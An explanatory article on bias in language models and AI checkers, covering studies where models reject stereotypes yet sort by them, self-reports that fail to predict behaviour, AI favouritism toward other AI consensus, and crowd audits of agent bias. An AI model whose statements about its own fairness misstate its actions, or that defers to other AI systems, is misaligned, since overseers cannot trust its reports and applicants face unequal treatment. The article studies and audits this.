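In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues concluded from three further experiments that people who train AI tend to rely on intuition and often embed their biases in the AI. "Bias" here means rejecting unfair offers when accepting them would earn more, not favouring a group. The title of their 2026 paper on political groups, *Partisan by Proxy*, suggests that party loyalties can extend to AI. Godazgar and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that people's perceptions of an AI can shape how they treat it.

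An AI can also pick up favouritism that nobody meant to teach it. Nearly all language models without further training complete sentences that begin "We are" more favourably than those that begin "They are". Selecting training data carefully can reduce this bias considerably.

### Language models that reject stereotypes and still use them

If people overlook biased advice or knowingly accept it, an organisation might use a language model to check their decisions. Most current models readily endorse equal treatment, but a checker has to apply that principle to particular cases.

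In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues compared models' statements with their choices. They gave eight models that showed little bias on standard tests two new tests covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The first test resembles the Implicit Association Test but does not measure speed. The model receives a list of words about home and work, and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern home, plus the share of Ben's that concern work, minus 1. If Julia gets six home words and one work word, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is

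6/7 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.71

where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split. The second test asks the model to make a decision about two people together, for example which of them should study science and which should study humanities.

The models produced stereotyped answers on both tests. They had little information besides the names, so they might rely on stereotypes less when they have full applications. But the results show that a model's rejection of a stereotype is poor evidence that its choices will avoid it.

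In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models' statements about their own future behaviour are accurate. They used questionnaires to ask 11 models how they intended to act in a particular task, then gave them the task. They repeated this many times with slightly different settings and instructions, and checked whether, within each model, stronger statements of intent went with matching behaviour. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean perfect agreement.

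| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty about confidence** | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| **Giving in to a majority** | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| **Taking risks in a card game** | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| **Sorting words by stereotype** | −0.59 | −0.66 |

What the model said about giving in to a majority matched what it did only when it could see its earlier answers, so it was probably following its own text as it would any other instruction. With stereotypes, the conditions that produced stronger statements of intent to avoid bias also produced more stereotyped sorting.

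Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who show more of a bias because they try so hard to suppress it. But a correlation isn't evidence that a model was trying to suppress anything. The sorting hardly changed between the two kinds of session, and the researchers think both the statements and the sorting reflect the model's training. A model would also need beliefs about its own choices to have a fairness blind spot in the sense used for people, and the result doesn't show that it has them.

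People's reports of their own bias were more useful in Axt and colleagues' experiments. The more participants thought they had favoured a group, the more they generally had. The comparison with models is loose because participants answered after the task, and the correlations were across different people, not repeated runs of one model. Results also varied widely between models, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, an organisation shouldn't choose a model as a checker because it says it will be fair.

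### When an AI checks another AI

A model may also treat advice differently depending on who seems to have given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that a language model conformed more to its own group, even when the groups had meaningless labels such as Blue and Green. The effects were smaller than in people, and reasoning before answering suppressed them. The model's favouritism was strongest towards a consensus of AI systems, though it did not discount a human consensus. An AI checker might therefore accept a recommendation too readily when several other AI systems agree on it.

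Similar favouritism might arise between AI agents that are given personas, which are descriptions of a character for the model to play. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) tests for this by adapting the minimal-group experiments. It gives each agent one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. A simple precaution is to avoid telling a checker who or what made a recommendation unless the checker needs that information.

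### A crowd that checks AI agents

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions such as ordering lunch or filling in a census form. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, create 20 personas for each of several racial, gender and political groups. The model then played each persona and chose between two reasonable actions. They collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

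Some differences were extreme. Only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona in the other political groups did. In another case, all the non-binary personas made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. In nearly half of the cases, at least one group was unanimous, although its 20 members had different backgrounds and personalities.

The 506 cases came from 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, but this does not mean that 63% of everyday decisions are biased. The researchers were deliberately searching for differences, and could replace a scenario up to three times if it did not produce one. With four attempts at the usual 5% level, a combination with no real difference would have up to

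1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

chance of producing a false positive. Chance can't explain most of the results, though, because two other models ranked the groups' choices in much the same way in over 90% of the 306 cases that the researchers repeated. Those models used the same personas, so some of the stereotyping may have entered when GPT-5.4 wrote the characters, before any of them made a choice.

A model that plays a Native American character as someone who avoids online forms is stereotyping, but it has not yet treated a real person unequally. Harm could come when an agent acting for a Native American user assumes the same preference. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent phoning a clinic instead of booking online, which leaves the user with fewer records if something goes wrong. They did not test agents working for real users.

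They then asked 500 American adults to compare pairs of cases and choose which more urgently needed a review for AI bias. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Still, across all the answers, people tended to give priority to decisions with high stakes and to cases in which a whole group acted alike. They gave the lowest priority to cases about gender, and ranked the name tags 276th out of 306.

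Some of the explanations show how a biased result can get past a human checker. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, but another thought it "definitely fits" how a woman would act. Someone else doubted a result in which men called caregivers more often than women did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure."

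These people were looking for bias and still used their own stereotypes to decide what looked wrong. Only a few gave such explanations, and choosing to review one case first does not mean they judged the other one fair. But a recruiter who reviews an AI's shortlist could do the same, questioning a surprising result and approving one that fits her expectations, even if she sincerely believes in equal treatment.

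### Testing a checker by its choices

An employer can audit a language model like any other hiring algorithm, by changing only the name on an application. Each version should go into a separate conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. A reliable test needs hundreds of decisions, which a model can produce quickly. The employer should use real tasks and repeat the test whenever the model changes. It should also check whether the model's answers condemn a manager for a pattern that appears in the model's own decisions, as happened in the experiments on Bayesian hypocrisy.

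Employers can also hide applicants' group membership from the model that scores applications. Someone still needs that information to compare the groups' success rates, but an ordinary statistical program can make the comparison without evaluating any applicant.
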